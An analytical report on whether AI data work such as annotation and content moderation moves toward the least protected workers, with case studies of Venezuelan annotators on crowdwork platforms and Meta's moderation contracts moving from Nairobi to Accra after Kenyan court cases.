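# Does AI data collection move toward the least protected people?

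## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Most AI systems learn from examples, many of which people are paid to produce, sort or check. Researchers call this data work. Workers outline pedestrians in street photographs, transcribe speech, pick the better of two chatbot answers, or fold shirts while wearing a camera on their forehead. Many live in India, the Philippines, Kenya or Venezuela, and many do not know which company will use the result.

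A common charge against the industry is that this work moves toward the people with the least protection. Protection here means the labour and data rights that authorities enforce in practice, which may be much weaker than those written in law. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (2023), warned of "social dumping into less protected and regulated labor markets". GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study for Germany's development agency, lists weak regulation, scarce jobs and high youth unemployment among the conditions that favour outsourcing to poorer countries.

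Places with weak protection also tend to have low wages and many unemployed graduates, and some have had a collapsing currency. Data work might be located in much the same places whichever of these conditions attracted the contracts.

### How developers get data from people

Annotation means attaching labels, ratings or corrections to data so that a model can learn from them. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) gives the example of speech recognition. Some workers are paid to record their own voices, and others transcribe the recordings and mark the speaker's mood or background noise. Once the model is running, more workers check its output, and some step in manually when it cannot handle a case.

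Preference feedback is a kind of annotation in which a person judges which of two model answers is better, and developers train the model toward the answers people prefer. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results through the contractor Telus, described a similar task in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Google runs one query through two versions of its search algorithm, and the rater ranks the two sets of results side by side.

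Content moderators judge whether users' posts break a platform's rules. They do this to keep the platform usable, but their decisions often become training data for the software that filters posts automatically, so moderation belongs in this report too.

People who are recorded or scanned supply a voice, an iris or the movements of their hands at work rather than judgment. Robot developers, for instance, want egocentric video, footage from a camera worn on the head or body that shows a robot how people do a task. Someone who labels a stranger's photograph mostly needs labour rights: pay, breaks and an enforceable contract. Someone whose own body or home goes into the dataset also needs informed consent, which means agreeing freely and understanding what the company collects, who will hold it and how it will be used. An inducement (a payment or reward for agreeing) sways a person who is short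 of food more than one who isn't, and past some point the agreement is hard to call free.

### Who stands between developer and worker

Developers seldom hire these people themselves. An outsourcing firm such as Sama, CloudFactory or Teleperformance employs workers, usually in an office and often on short contracts, and sells their work to a client. A crowdwork platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Clickworker is a website that gives tasks to people it treats as self-employed and pays them by the task or the hour. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that most data workers use such platforms, where they count as independent "work providers". Some arrangements are mixed. For example, GIZ reports that in September 2025 Uber began a pilot that lets its drivers in 12 Indian cities do labelling and similar tasks.

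There can be several layers of contractors between a company and the people who do its data work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that GlobalLogic, which supplies raters for Google's products, employs some of them directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. Tubaro reports that workers in Madagascar sometimes win tasks and pass them on to family and friends. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, mention Kenyan labellers on the platform Remotasks who did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, a large American data company.

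These intermediaries complicate the question of migration because "the work left" can describe several decisions by different parties. The developer may have dropped an outsourcing firm. The firm may have moved the contract to another of its offices. A platform may have closed its accounts in one country without the client knowing or caring.

### How many data workers there are

Nobody has a good count of data workers. The most widely circulated figure, between 154 million and 435 million people, comes from the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023). The Express Tribune's *World's first gig economy treaty adopted at ILO* (2026) still quoted the upper number. But the Bank counted online gig workers of every kind, including translators and web designers, and data workers are an unknown fraction of them. Du and Okolo mistakenly present roughly the same range as a count of "data laborers".

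The two ends of the range come from methods that measure different things. For the low end, the World Bank team gathered registration numbers from platforms, predicted the missing ones largely from web traffic, and divided the total by 1.83 because the average worker has accounts on nearly two platforms. This method missed much Chinese activity. For the high end, the team asked internet users in 17 low- and middle-income countries whether they had done any short online job through a website or app in the past twelve months. Of the 7,015 people who finished the survey, 956 were online gig workers. The team weighted the answers, scaled them up to each country's internet population, and extrapolated to whole regions. For example, it estimated 17.5 million workers in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Since those three countries account for about 81 percent of sub-Saharan African traffic to gig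 platforms, it estimated 21.7 million for the region. The team did not survey North America, so it added 22 million from an older study of registered accounts.

The 435 million figure includes anyone who did even one small task last spring. When the team checked its survey method against Vietnam's labour force survey, its results were fairly close for people who live mainly from online gigs, but more than four times higher when occasional workers were included.

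The number of online workers depends heavily on what "worker" means. *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021) estimates that there were 163 million registered profiles. About 19 million of those had ever obtained any work, and about 5 million had finished ten projects or earned $1,000. The loosest definition therefore gives a count more than thirty times as large as the strictest, before any correction for shared accounts. In the surveys the paper used, 21 percent of workers had shared an account or hired someone to help.

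These counts also miss employees of outsourcing firms, who need no freelance profile. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) found that some firms describe what they do only as "call centre services". The International Labour Organization's range of 150 to 400 million, reported in People Matters' *ILO adopts first global labour standard for platform economy workers*, resembles the World Bank's but also includes delivery riders and taxi drivers.

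Estimates for data work alone are far smaller. *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (Oxford Economics, 2025), which Scale AI commissioned, estimates that about 200,000 people in the United States earned money from annotation in 2024. AWU-CWA and TechEquity guess that "tens of thousands" work for the companies that build the big general-purpose models, directly or through suppliers, but add that public data is not enough to determine the number. GIZ puts the worldwide total in the millions, which is the best current estimate. Any more precise figure for data work alone is a guess.

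To tell whether the work is moving, the trend in each country matters more than the total, but it is less well recorded. The best-known tracker of online freelancing, the Online Labour Index, stopped collecting data in September 2024. The Online Labour Observatory's *Decoding the Online Labour Index (2016–2024)* describes the index's worker data as a proof of concept and warns that apparent shifts between countries probably reflect gaps in collection.

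### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who say that data work flows to the least protected may mean any of these:

- Data work clusters where protection is weak.
- It went there because protection is weak.
- It leaves when authorities or courts enforce protection.

The evidence for clustering is decent, but clustering shows only where the work is at one moment. The claims about migration concern why work came and why it leaves, and either can be true without the other. A firm might come to a city for its low wages and leave because of a lawsuit. Another might come because inspections are lax and stay after they tighten, because by then it has two thousand trained workers there. Economists have debated a similar claim about polluting factories, the pollution haven hypothesis, for decades.

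Tubaro's two countries show that clustering is poor evidence of cause. Argentina has historically strong labour law. People there took up platform work during an economic crisis because the platforms pay in dollars, and they typically keep a local job and do tasks on the side. Madagascar is one of the poorest countries in the world, and its main client is France, the former colonial power, with which it shares a language and much of its legal tradition. Hardship and payment in dollars explain most of the work in Argentina, and low wages and a shared language explain most of it in Madagascar, though one could also explain both cases by weak protection.

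French companies send work to Antananarivo rather than Nairobi because of language, but the work left France because of cost, which includes the cost of protecting workers. The choice of a French-speaking city therefore doesn't rule out a move toward less protected people.

### Weakly protected countries and weakly protected groups

Ranking countries by their labour law and checking whether data work moves down the ranking is a poor test, because protection also varies within countries. Argentina has strong labour law, but it doesn't cover platform workers. In the United States, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers and found a median wage of $15 an hour, with a quarter of respondents on public assistance. About a fifth worked as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or compensation for injury. The organisers recruited through social media and worker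 networks, which probably drew in people with grievances. Oxford Economics surveyed 914 annotators on Scale AI's own platform, Outlier, and described graduates who like the flexible hours. Each sponsor has a stake in its result, but both groups of workers clearly exist.

Work can move toward less protected people without crossing a border. A firm can replace employees with contractors in the same town, or turn to prisoners, refugees or students, whose legal position is weaker than that of the citizens around them. A test that only compares countries would miss these changes.

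Crowdwork platforms also weaken the effect of national law. Fairwork, a research network based at Oxford and in Berlin, rated 16 large platforms in 2025. According to Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing*, only four could show that their workers consistently earn the local minimum wage after costs. Fairwork also surveyed more than 750 workers in 100 countries, and 31 percent had at some point gone unpaid. A platform that treats all its workers as self-employed applies the same low standard in every country. It has little to gain from avoiding a strict country, because it doesn't pay for that country's protections anyway, at least until a court there orders it to.

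### Ethics dumping

Some critics call the export of risky data collection "ethics dumping". The term comes from a European Commission research funding call of December 2013, *Reducing the risk of exporting non ethical practices to third countries*, which defined it as exporting research practices "that would not be accepted in Europe on ethical grounds". A researcher can do this on purpose, by choosing a country for its lax rules, or through ignorance of the standards that should apply.

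*Decolonial AI* (2020) applied the idea to AI companies. Its example is Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy, which chose Kenya and Nigeria as testing grounds partly because their data protection law was weaker than Britain's. This example directly illustrates the claim about arrival.

The term assumes that the exporter escapes a stricter standard at home, so it fits some data work better than others. For paid annotation, the home standard is itself loose. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) compared papers from leading AI venues with psychology papers that also used paid online workers. The psychologists frequently reported an ethics review and what they paid. The AI researchers did so far less often, although their venues had similar guidance. If nobody asks for a review at home, moving the work abroad evades little. The term fits iris scanning and filming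 inside homes better, because many richer countries have consent rules for these, and a company that goes elsewhere may be escaping them.

### A simple model of where the work goes

Suppose a buyer compares places only by what a usable label costs:

cost per accepted label = (hourly wage + hourly cost of enforced protections + hourly expected liability) / accepted labels per hour

Enforced protections are benefits such as paid leave, social insurance and counselling, which cost an employer nothing where nobody enforces them. Expected liability is the chance of a lawsuit or fine multiplied by its size, divided by the hours worked. An accepted label is one that passes the client's quality check. The dollar figures that follow are invented.

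- Country A: (2.00 + 0.30 + 0.10) / 40 = $0.060
- Country B: (1.90 + 0.20 + 0.10) / 32 = $0.069
- Country A after enforcement: (2.00 + 1.00 + 0.60) / 40 = $0.090

At first, B has lower wages and weaker protection than A but still loses the contract, because fewer of its workers' labels pass the check. Then the courts in A start to enforce the law, and a contract for ten million labels now costs $900,000 in A and $687,500 in B. The contract moves to B if the total cost of recruiting, training and poor work in the first weeks is less than about $212,500.

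If switching were free, enforcement could add 35 cents an hour to A's costs before they matched B's. If switching cost $100,000, A could absorb 75 cents an hour before losing the contract. Places with a large trained workforce can therefore enforce more protection than their governments may think before losing contracts.

The contract would also move to B if nobody enforced anything in A but wages there rose from $2.00 to $3.20 an hour, because the cost per label would again be $0.090. Or A could stay the same while B's currency collapsed until its workers accepted $1.50 an hour. B's cost per label would then fall to about $0.056, below A's, although protection had not changed anywhere. Someone who sees only that the work went from A to B cannot tell which of these happened.

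The bottom half of the fraction, accepted answers per hour, explains why some work goes to richer countries instead. Chemistry problems that call for a trained chemist are an example. In a rich country (the numbers are still invented), the chemist costs $50 an hour with everything included and produces five accepted answers an hour, so each costs $10. Workers in A without that training cost $2.40 an hour and produce one accepted answer in five hours, so each costs $12. The work goes to the rich country even though an hour there costs about twenty times as much. If nobody within reach in A can produce an acceptable answer, the work can't go there at any wage. The American workforce that Oxford Economics surveyed is at least consistent with this, since 84 percent had a bachelor's degree or more, twice the share among American workers generally. But education as such is not scarce in poor countries.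 Three quarters of the Madagascan data workers whom Tubaro describes have a higher education degree. The argument therefore applies only to skills that are rare locally, not to all skilled work.

The model is crude. Liability often falls on the intermediary, so the developer may only pay a higher price, or may not be affected at all. Some protections, like rest and training, may increase the number of accepted labels and so offset part of their cost. A firm can also respond to enforcement without moving, by reclassifying its staff, automating the task, or paying the added cost.

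### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each documented case, whether or not it looks like a good example of the claim:

1. Did the work arrive when protection was weak?
2. Did it leave when authorities or courts enforced protection?
3. Was the new place less protected?
4. Does another cause explain the move as well?

Work arriving where protection is weak is only weak evidence for the claim, since this happens in nearly any low-wage country. Work leaving after enforcement is much stronger evidence, provided the dates fit. A ruling in June cannot have closed an office in January of the same year, but a lawsuit filed the previous autumn might have, because expected liability rises long before a verdict. The destination also matters, because a firm avoiding protection should move somewhere with less of it. If the work goes to a country with higher pay and stronger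 courts, something else probably drove the decision, or the task itself had changed. If wages, language, skill or a cancelled contract would have produced the same move, the case is consistent with the claim but doesn't favour it over other explanations. Work that stays after enforcement counts against the claim, as does work that arrives where protection is strong.

Individual cases are limited as evidence of cause, as Tubaro concedes about her own. Most become public through lawsuits and exposés, and few reporters write about a contract that stayed in place after a labour inspection, so the known cases probably overrepresent contracts that moved. A comparison of two places with similar wages and the same language but different labour enforcement would avoid these problems, as would a company's own record of why it moved.

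## Venezuela: annotation platforms during an economic collapse

In 2017, while Venezuela's economy was collapsing, carmakers began buying enormous quantities of labelled driving footage. By the end of 2018, Venezuelans made up most of the workforce on two of the main platforms that labelled it. Almost no authority protected these workers, which is consistent with the claim that data collection moves toward the least protected people. But they were also poor, well educated and online, and any of these traits could explain why the work went to them.

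### Why carmakers needed so much labelling

Self-driving cars are trained on video stills in which people have marked the pedestrians, lanes and traffic lights. In the most laborious version, semantic segmentation, the annotator assigns every pixel to an object. This could take up to two hours per image without software help, according to Schmidt's *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data* (2019). In mid-2018 Scale AI's website offered a fully segmented image for $6.40. If an image took two hours, that left $3.20 per hour of work to cover the annotator's pay and all the company's other costs. Software that labels images in advance shortens the job, but Schmidt concluded that platforms could not make a profit at such prices if they paid a Western minimum wage.

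The carmakers also wanted at least 99 percent accuracy. Amazon Mechanical Turk, where clients deal directly with an anonymous crowd, couldn't guarantee this. New specialist platforms guaranteed it by training workers, tracking each person's accuracy and checking the labels in several rounds. Most had one name for clients and another for workers. Mighty AI's site for workers was Spare5, Hive's was Hive Micro (or Hive Work), and Scale's was Remotasks.

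### How Venezuelans came to the platforms

Oil brought in 99 percent of Venezuela's export earnings, and its price fell sharply in mid-2014. Posada (2024), in *Deeply Embedded Wages*, reports that official inflation reached 130,000 percent in 2018 and that by 2021 the minimum wage was worth less than $20 a month. But much of what an online worker needs remained from the years of high oil revenue. Electricity was free, the state subsidised internet access, and many families had a Canaima, a laptop that the government gave to schoolchildren. People could get online despite routine power cuts.

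MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) gives the commonly cited figure that by mid-2018 about 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with Hive Micro and Spare5, making up 75 percent of their workforces. This is a rough estimate by Schmidt, who inferred workers' nationalities from web traffic. Venezuela's share was around 75 percent at Spare5 throughout 2018 and rose from 55 to 75 percent at Hive during the year. Hive's chief executive told him that its crowd had grown from 100,000 to 300,000 in six months. Since Spare5 was also growing quickly, Schmidt reasoned that at least 200,000 Venezuelans must have been looking for work on the two sites.

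Most of the 200,000 who looked for work probably earned very little, though some supported whole families. The Next Web (2018) reported that Hive had 700,000 workers and claimed to pay them tens of thousands of dollars a week in total. Even $100,000 a week would average about 14 cents per worker.

At first the platforms hardly needed to recruit. Venezuelans heard of them from friends, forums and YouTube, and switched between Hive and Spare5 as tasks ran out. A nursery school teacher in Brazil and a fashion retailer in Italy told Schmidt that their Spare5 earnings had dropped significantly after the Venezuelans joined, in one case from $100 to $50 a week. Pay for some tasks fell from 5 cents to 2 cents.

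Scale arrived later, having started in the Philippines and Kenya, which had low wages, good English and a history of outsourcing. In 2018 the Philippines and India each supplied 31 percent of Remotasks' traffic. MIT Technology Review found that in 2019 Scale noticed more sign-ups from Venezuela and began to recruit there aggressively with referral codes and social media advertising. Scale's executives wanted to make the country a hub for their most labour-intensive lidar projects, in which workers label three-dimensional laser scans of streets. Later that year Uber bought Mighty AI and restricted access to Spare5, and many of Spare5's workers moved to Remotasks.

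### Remotasks Plus

In early 2020 Scale launched Remotasks Plus, an invitation-only programme that it advertised on a special page for Venezuelans. Scale presented the programme as help for people in a historic crisis. Ordinary Remotasks workers earned money by the task, but Plus members would get a minimum hourly wage, bonuses, more training and, it seemed, a chance to advance inside the company. The pandemic began within a month, and membership grew quickly.

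Members soon complained that the system undercounted their hours and that Scale suspended people who were too slow or imprecise. After a few months Scale stopped paying for more than 60 hours a week. It kept posting advertisements with pictures of stacks of dollars. At the start of 2021 it cut the bonuses, and in April it closed the programme and moved everyone back to ordinary Remotasks. It told members on Discord, a chat service, that Plus had been an experiment and was now over. Many say they never received their last payment. Scale told MIT Technology Review that its records showed no outstanding payments.

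Workers who complained risked losing access to work. Ricardo Huggines, a former computer engineer, said that Scale removed him from Plus for objecting too loudly to lower pay and heavier workloads. The company replied that it investigates all complaints and may revoke access for persistently poor work, fraud or spam. Posada's *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work*, which draws on interviews with 38 workers in 2021 and gives the platforms pseudonyms, describes a similar case. A man in an hourly programme on "Tasksource" asked one morning why the platform hadn't counted a night's work of seven or eight hours. A moderator told him to wait for a solution. When he tried to log in that evening, he found that the platform had expelled him from the group.

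### What the work paid

Schmidt estimated that in 2018 experienced annotators earned between $1 and $2 an hour, and beginners much less. Rest of World's *Training Self-Driving Cars for $1 An Hour* (August 2021) gave a similar rate in its headline. In April 2022 Matt Park, Scale's senior vice president of operations, told MIT Technology Review that workers in Venezuela averaged a little more than 90 cents an hour. The magazine's reporter in Venezuela opened an account and earned 11 cents in two hours, which included a tutorial and twenty tasks at a penny each. This doesn't refute Park's average, because the reporter was a beginner, as every worker is at first.

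Workers in Venezuela suspected that Scale treated them worse than annotators in richer countries. Park answered that the company sets pay by project, not by geography. Even if that is true, Venezuelans could still earn less, because a platform also decides which countries get which projects. By contrast, the chief technology officer of Appen, an older Australian platform that many Venezuelans used, said the company adjusts pay per task to the minimum wage where each worker lives.

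Scale said in 2025 that its hourly rates at least match the local minimum wage. That standard requires very little pay in Venezuela, where the minimum wage in 2021 came to less than 12 cents an hour for full-time work.

### Venezuelans compared with Argentines and Brazilians

Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) provide the best comparison in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*. They gave the same questionnaire to data workers in three countries, mostly as a paid task on the crowdwork platform Microworkers.

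| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 220 | 477 | 214 |
| Survey dates | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2021–22 |
| University degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
| Women | 30% | 64% | 36% |
| Data work is the main income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| More than 20 tasks a month | 19% | 11% | 51% |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $83 | $112 | $70 |
| Earnings go mostly to necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |

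Nobody knows the full population of these platforms, so the samples can't represent it. Microworkers also hosts paid "likes" and other odd jobs alongside AI training. Even so, the difference in dependence is too large to dismiss. Venezuelans did the most tasks and earned the least, partly because they accepted jobs that others refused, such as solving captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, for $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand.

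Argentines mostly wanted savings in a currency that held its value. In 2022 the unofficial exchange rate averaged 98 percent above the official one, so dollars that arrived outside the banks bought almost twice as many pesos. Brazil's economy was steadier, and the work there attracted people on the edge of the job market, many of them mothers who needed to earn from home.

The average Venezuelan wage at the time was $138 a month, too little to feed a household. At Scale's 90 cents an hour, someone working 40 hours a week would have earned about $156 a month, slightly more than the average. The survey's respondents, who worked on other platforms, made less than half as much. For many people, the shortage of tasks was probably as serious a problem as the hourly rate.

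### How workers organised

Venezuelans were more likely than any other nationality in the survey to join online groups of data workers, and they often founded them. Posada found groups on Facebook, Discord, WhatsApp and Telegram with a few dozen to about 12,000 members. Members of the large open groups exchanged advice and criticised the platforms. Small private groups charged $3 to $5 a month and checked each member's address against the electoral register, mainly so that members could trust one another when changing digital dollars into bolivars. The private groups also offered Spanish guides to the English instructions, and bots that alerted members when a task appeared.

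One group of workers on Appen worked out that the platform showed different tasks to different people. Whenever a task appeared in one member's queue, that person sent the link to the others, and anyone who clicked in time could do the work and get paid. Other workers used software to disguise their location and pass as residents of neighbouring countries, although most platforms close accounts for this.

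All of this helped people get more work, but it gave them little power over the terms of that work. After Tasksource closed its hourly programme, Facebook users proposed a strike, and one of them said that striking had worked in the Philippines. The strike never happened because too many people depended on the platform. *Uninvited Protagonists* (Torres Cierpe and Tubaro, 2025) likewise found that Venezuelan workers were more inclined to cope and adapt than to resist openly.

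### The work as a lifeline

Many workers were still glad to have the platforms. Oskarina Fuentes, one of them, trained for the oil industry and joined Appen while she was a student. She moved to Colombia in 2019 and became seriously ill with diabetes. Appen paid about as much as her call centre job and let her rest at home, and for a time she averaged $70 a week. "I've survived because of this platform," she told MIT Technology Review. But by then she was also leaving an alarm on through the night to alert her to new tasks.

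Juan, whom Posada interviewed, had worked on a farm in Colombia, sometimes for 14 hours a day. Annotation let him return to Venezuela, live with his family and set his own hours. Another worker, Javier, kept his savings in the digital dollars that a platform paid him, because bolivars lost value within hours. Even people with a formal income had poor alternatives to annotation. Melba, who had retired from the state oil company, had a monthly pension worth about one US dollar, which would not buy half a dozen eggs.

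The three Venezuelans in Schmidt's study earned $20 to $50 a week, enjoyed the work, and seemed well off to their neighbours. Mighty AI had recommended most of his interviewees as especially successful, so they were hardly typical. One of the Venezuelans, a student, taught friends and relatives to do the tasks although he knew more workers would push down the price. He said some colleagues wanted to keep "the goose that lays the golden eggs" secret, but he felt he had no right to.

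These accounts are persuasive evidence that people were better off with the platforms than without them. They don't show whether the pay was fair, since people would have welcomed almost any payment in dollars.

### Fewer tasks, and new recruits elsewhere

Appen had once offered tasks around the clock, but they began to run out in 2020 as many new workers joined during the pandemic. New accounts received almost no tasks, and people bought established ones on an underground market. Some clients also turned away from Venezuelan workers. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that for a time limited Venezuelans to 10 percent of the tasks in its international projects, partly to diversify its workforce and partly because it considered their work poor. The researchers attribute the quality problems to power cuts, slow connections and old computers.

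Meanwhile, Scale was recruiting across Asia, Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arabic-speaking countries. By 2022 Venezuela's share of Remotasks logins was falling. Annotators in North Africa, where the platform had arrived within the previous two years, told MIT Technology Review that Scale had cut their pay by more than a third in a few months. When some protested, the company threatened to ban anyone who engaged in "revolutions and protests", according to workers and screenshots from the project's Discord server. Scale said it had brought the project's rates into line with those of similar projects. It also advertised and ran training camps in Kenya, where it closed many accounts in March 2024.

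Generative AI then changed what clients wanted. Rest of World's *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them* reported in 2025 that workers and researchers blamed generative AI for making such jobs scarce and badly paid. It can't be the whole explanation, because the shortage began two years before ChatGPT appeared. In October 2025, Rojas's AFP report *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* found Fuentes still in Colombia, working for five platforms at 5 to 25 cents a task. She said a former employer owed her about $900. At the same time, Outlier, another Scale platform, was offering experts $30 to $50 an hour, including for computer coding in Spanish. Some Venezuelan engineers may qualify, but most people who drew boxes around cars for a living won't. The platforms keep their national figures secret, so the number of Venezuelans still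 doing annotation in 2026 is unknown.

### The four questions

The work arrived when protection was weak. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli et al., 2024) dates the influx of Venezuelans to the platforms from about 2017, when the state was already failing. Posada found that by 2021 the platforms paid no tax in Venezuela and no regulator there constrained them. The platforms could close a worker's account and keep the money in it.

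Scale cut pay and closed Remotasks Plus with no reported lawsuit or inspection in Venezuela. The case therefore can't show whether enforcement drives work away, but it does show that a platform may close a programme without legal pressure. If a platform leaves another country after a lawsuit, the lawsuit may not be the cause.

Workers had less protection in practice in Venezuela than in Italy, and probably less than in Brazil, whose workers lost tasks to Venezuela. The later expansion into North Africa and Kenya is harder to describe as a search for weaker protection, because it would be hard to find much less protection than Venezuelan workers had.

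The platforms' arrival in Venezuela can be explained at least as well by the fact that Venezuelans were poor, educated and connected to the internet, with weak labour law playing little part. Posada calls the economic crisis the most important reason, and Schmidt stresses the unusual mixture of poverty and good infrastructure. Most Venezuelans also joined the platforms to earn dollars, before any platform tried to recruit them. The three-country survey supports this explanation. Argentina has protective labour law and Brazil loosened its own in 2017, yet about a third of respondents in each relied mainly on data work. In Venezuela, where the currency had become almost worthless, most respondents did. But the survey is better evidence of why people signed up than of why companies recruited them. And since the platforms treated everyone as self-employed, Argentina's stronger law gave the platforms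 little reason to stay away.

Poverty and weak protection are also hard to separate here. A minimum wage is a labour protection, and inflation made Venezuela's almost worthless without anyone repealing it. Remotasks Plus offered hourly pay, training and close supervision, which make a contractor look like an employee. Schmidt had warned in 2019 that the specialist platforms risked lawsuits over this, and the American platform CrowdFlower had already settled one in 2015. Scale may have felt safer trying Plus in a country where nobody was likely to sue, but it later offered the programme worldwide, which suggests that the legal risk did not worry it much. Weak protection probably did less to bring Scale to Venezuela than to let it stop paying after 60 hours and end the programme when it liked.

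## From Nairobi to Accra: Meta's contractors after workers went to court

Unlike Venezuela, Kenya has had several court cases that could show whether enforcing worker protections drives data work away. From 2019 to 2023, the outsourcing firm Sama moderated African Facebook posts in Nairobi for Meta, Facebook's owner. Former moderators sued both companies and won court orders. By 2025 the moderation was in Accra, the capital of Ghana, where lawyers for the workers say conditions are worse. This is the closest thing to a direct test, but Sama announced that it would stop moderating before any judge had ruled, and Meta first tried to send the work to another firm in Nairobi.

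### Sama's work for Meta and OpenAI

Sama, which has its headquarters in San Francisco and a large office in Nairobi, began as a non-profit that aimed to create technology jobs. In February 2019 Meta announced that Sama would help it open its first content review centre in sub-Saharan Africa, and Sama soon handled most of Facebook's moderation for the continent, according to Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*. The moderators came from several African countries. Associated Press (2026) reports that they described spending hours on videos that showed, among other things, children being molested and women being killed.

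Sama says it paid four times the local minimum wage. Its late founder, Leila Janah, argued that paying much more would "distort local labor markets".

Sama also labelled text for OpenAI. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that workers in Nairobi had read passages describing child abuse, murder and torture and labelled them by type, so that OpenAI could train a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama cancelled the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. Sama said OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories as part of a separate pilot project. The lawsuits had not yet begun, but TIME had just published an exposé of Sama's work for Facebook. By October 2023, Hellerstein reported, people who had worked on ChatGPT were making demands of the technology companies alongside moderators for Meta and TikTok.

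### The first lawsuits and the closure of the moderation office

Daniel Motaung, a South African graduate, joined Sama as a content moderator in 2019. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit* summarises his case. He says that Sama advertised the jobs under titles such as "call centre agents" and did not warn applicants about disturbing content. He left with diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder, severe depression and anxiety. He also tried to form a union, and Sama fired him soon afterwards. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

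On 10 May 2022 Motaung sued Sama and Meta in Nairobi's employment court. He asked for compensation, an independent human rights audit, and for outsourced moderators to get the same health care and pay scale as Meta's own employees. If he won equal pay, Meta would save little by outsourcing moderation to Nairobi, so the suit raised Meta's expected liability long before any verdict. Meta answered that it had never employed him and that Kenyan courts had no authority over a company not registered in Kenya.

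On 14 December 2022, two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan human rights group, filed another lawsuit, accusing Facebook of amplifying hatred during the war in Tigray. The father of one petitioner, Abrham Meareg, was a chemistry professor whom a group of men shot dead after Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the High Court later agreed to hear the case because Facebook's review centre was operating in Nairobi when the petitioners filed it. By keeping moderators in Nairobi, Meta had therefore exposed itself to claims unrelated to labour.

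A few weeks later, in January 2023, Sama told its moderators that it would make them redundant. There were 260 of them, according to *Meta has transplanted Facebook content moderation to Ghana* by Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the claimants. Accounts differ on who decided to close the office. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* attributes the decision to Meta, while TechCabal's *Majorel will lay off 200 employees* describes it as Sama's choice to give up that part of its business. Sama later said it regretted taking the work. No Kenyan judge had ruled against Meta when the redundancies were announced. The first such ruling came on 6 February, when Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case.

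### Majorel and the court orders

Meta at first kept the moderation in Kenya, turning to Majorel, a Luxembourg-based outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. Sama's moderators applied for jobs there and said that Majorel, on Meta's instructions, rejected them because they had worked at Sama. If that is true, the work was already moving toward less protected people within Nairobi. The new moderators would have had the same legal rights, but no union campaign or lawsuit to support them.

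Forty-four of Sama's moderators went to court on 17 March 2023, and more than 130 others joined them in April. On 20 March Justice Nduma Nderi barred Sama from dismissing the moderators, and Meta from bringing in a new moderation contractor, until the court had heard the moderators' application. But Sama stopped moderating that month, according to Meta. The moderators were still under contract but had no work, and Majorel could not assign the employees it had to Facebook.

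Later that year Majorel began laying off about 200 of its 1,200 Kenyan employees. It told TechCabal that the reason was restrictions on "a particular client contract due to a court order". Companies rarely explain publicly why data work has stopped, so this statement is unusually strong evidence that enforcement mattered.

But it is evidence of an unusual kind of enforcement. Nderi's order kept Majorel from doing the work in Nairobi at any price, rather than requiring better pay or counselling, which would have made moderation there more expensive. Meta could probably have complied by keeping the old moderators on, but Sama no longer wanted to employ them for this work, so Meta would have needed another way to manage them.

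On 2 June 2023 a second judge, Byram Ongaya, went further. He ruled that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software, and ordered it to provide medical, psychiatric and psychological care. In August Meta agreed to mediation, which failed before the end of the year. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, said the companies had only been stalling. The moderators also asked the court to punish Meta for disobeying its orders. In December a judge found that Meta was not in contempt, as The Star's *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023) reported, but gave the moderators 45 days to amend their application. Foxglove still maintains that Meta left Kenya instead of obeying the order.

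On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both labour cases. The ruling means Meta can be sued in Kenya, as newspapers reported, but the judges left for trial whether Meta employed the moderators and whether it does business in Kenya (*Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others*, Kenya Law, 2024). They upheld Nderi's freeze as a proper way to protect the moderators in the meantime.

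In a separate decision, the Court of Appeal judges set aside Ongaya's orders because he had in effect written a final judgment at a preliminary stage, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*. This voided the orders that would have improved psychological care, and the surviving order protected contracts for work that was already gone.

### Conditions in Nairobi and Accra

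Meta kept the new location secret until reporters revealed on 27 April 2025 that it was Accra. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media moderators' lives are getting worse* (2025) adds that moderators there were not allowed to tell even their families whom they worked for. The contractor was again Majorel, by then owned by the French outsourcing company Teleperformance. Meta had thus carried out much the same plan that the Kenyan court had stopped, but in another country. Lawyers put the number of moderators in Accra at about 150, according to eNCA's *Lawyers probe 'dire' conditions for Meta content moderators in Ghana*. Sama had 260 in Nairobi, so some of the African moderation may have gone elsewhere, or Meta may have automated or dropped it.

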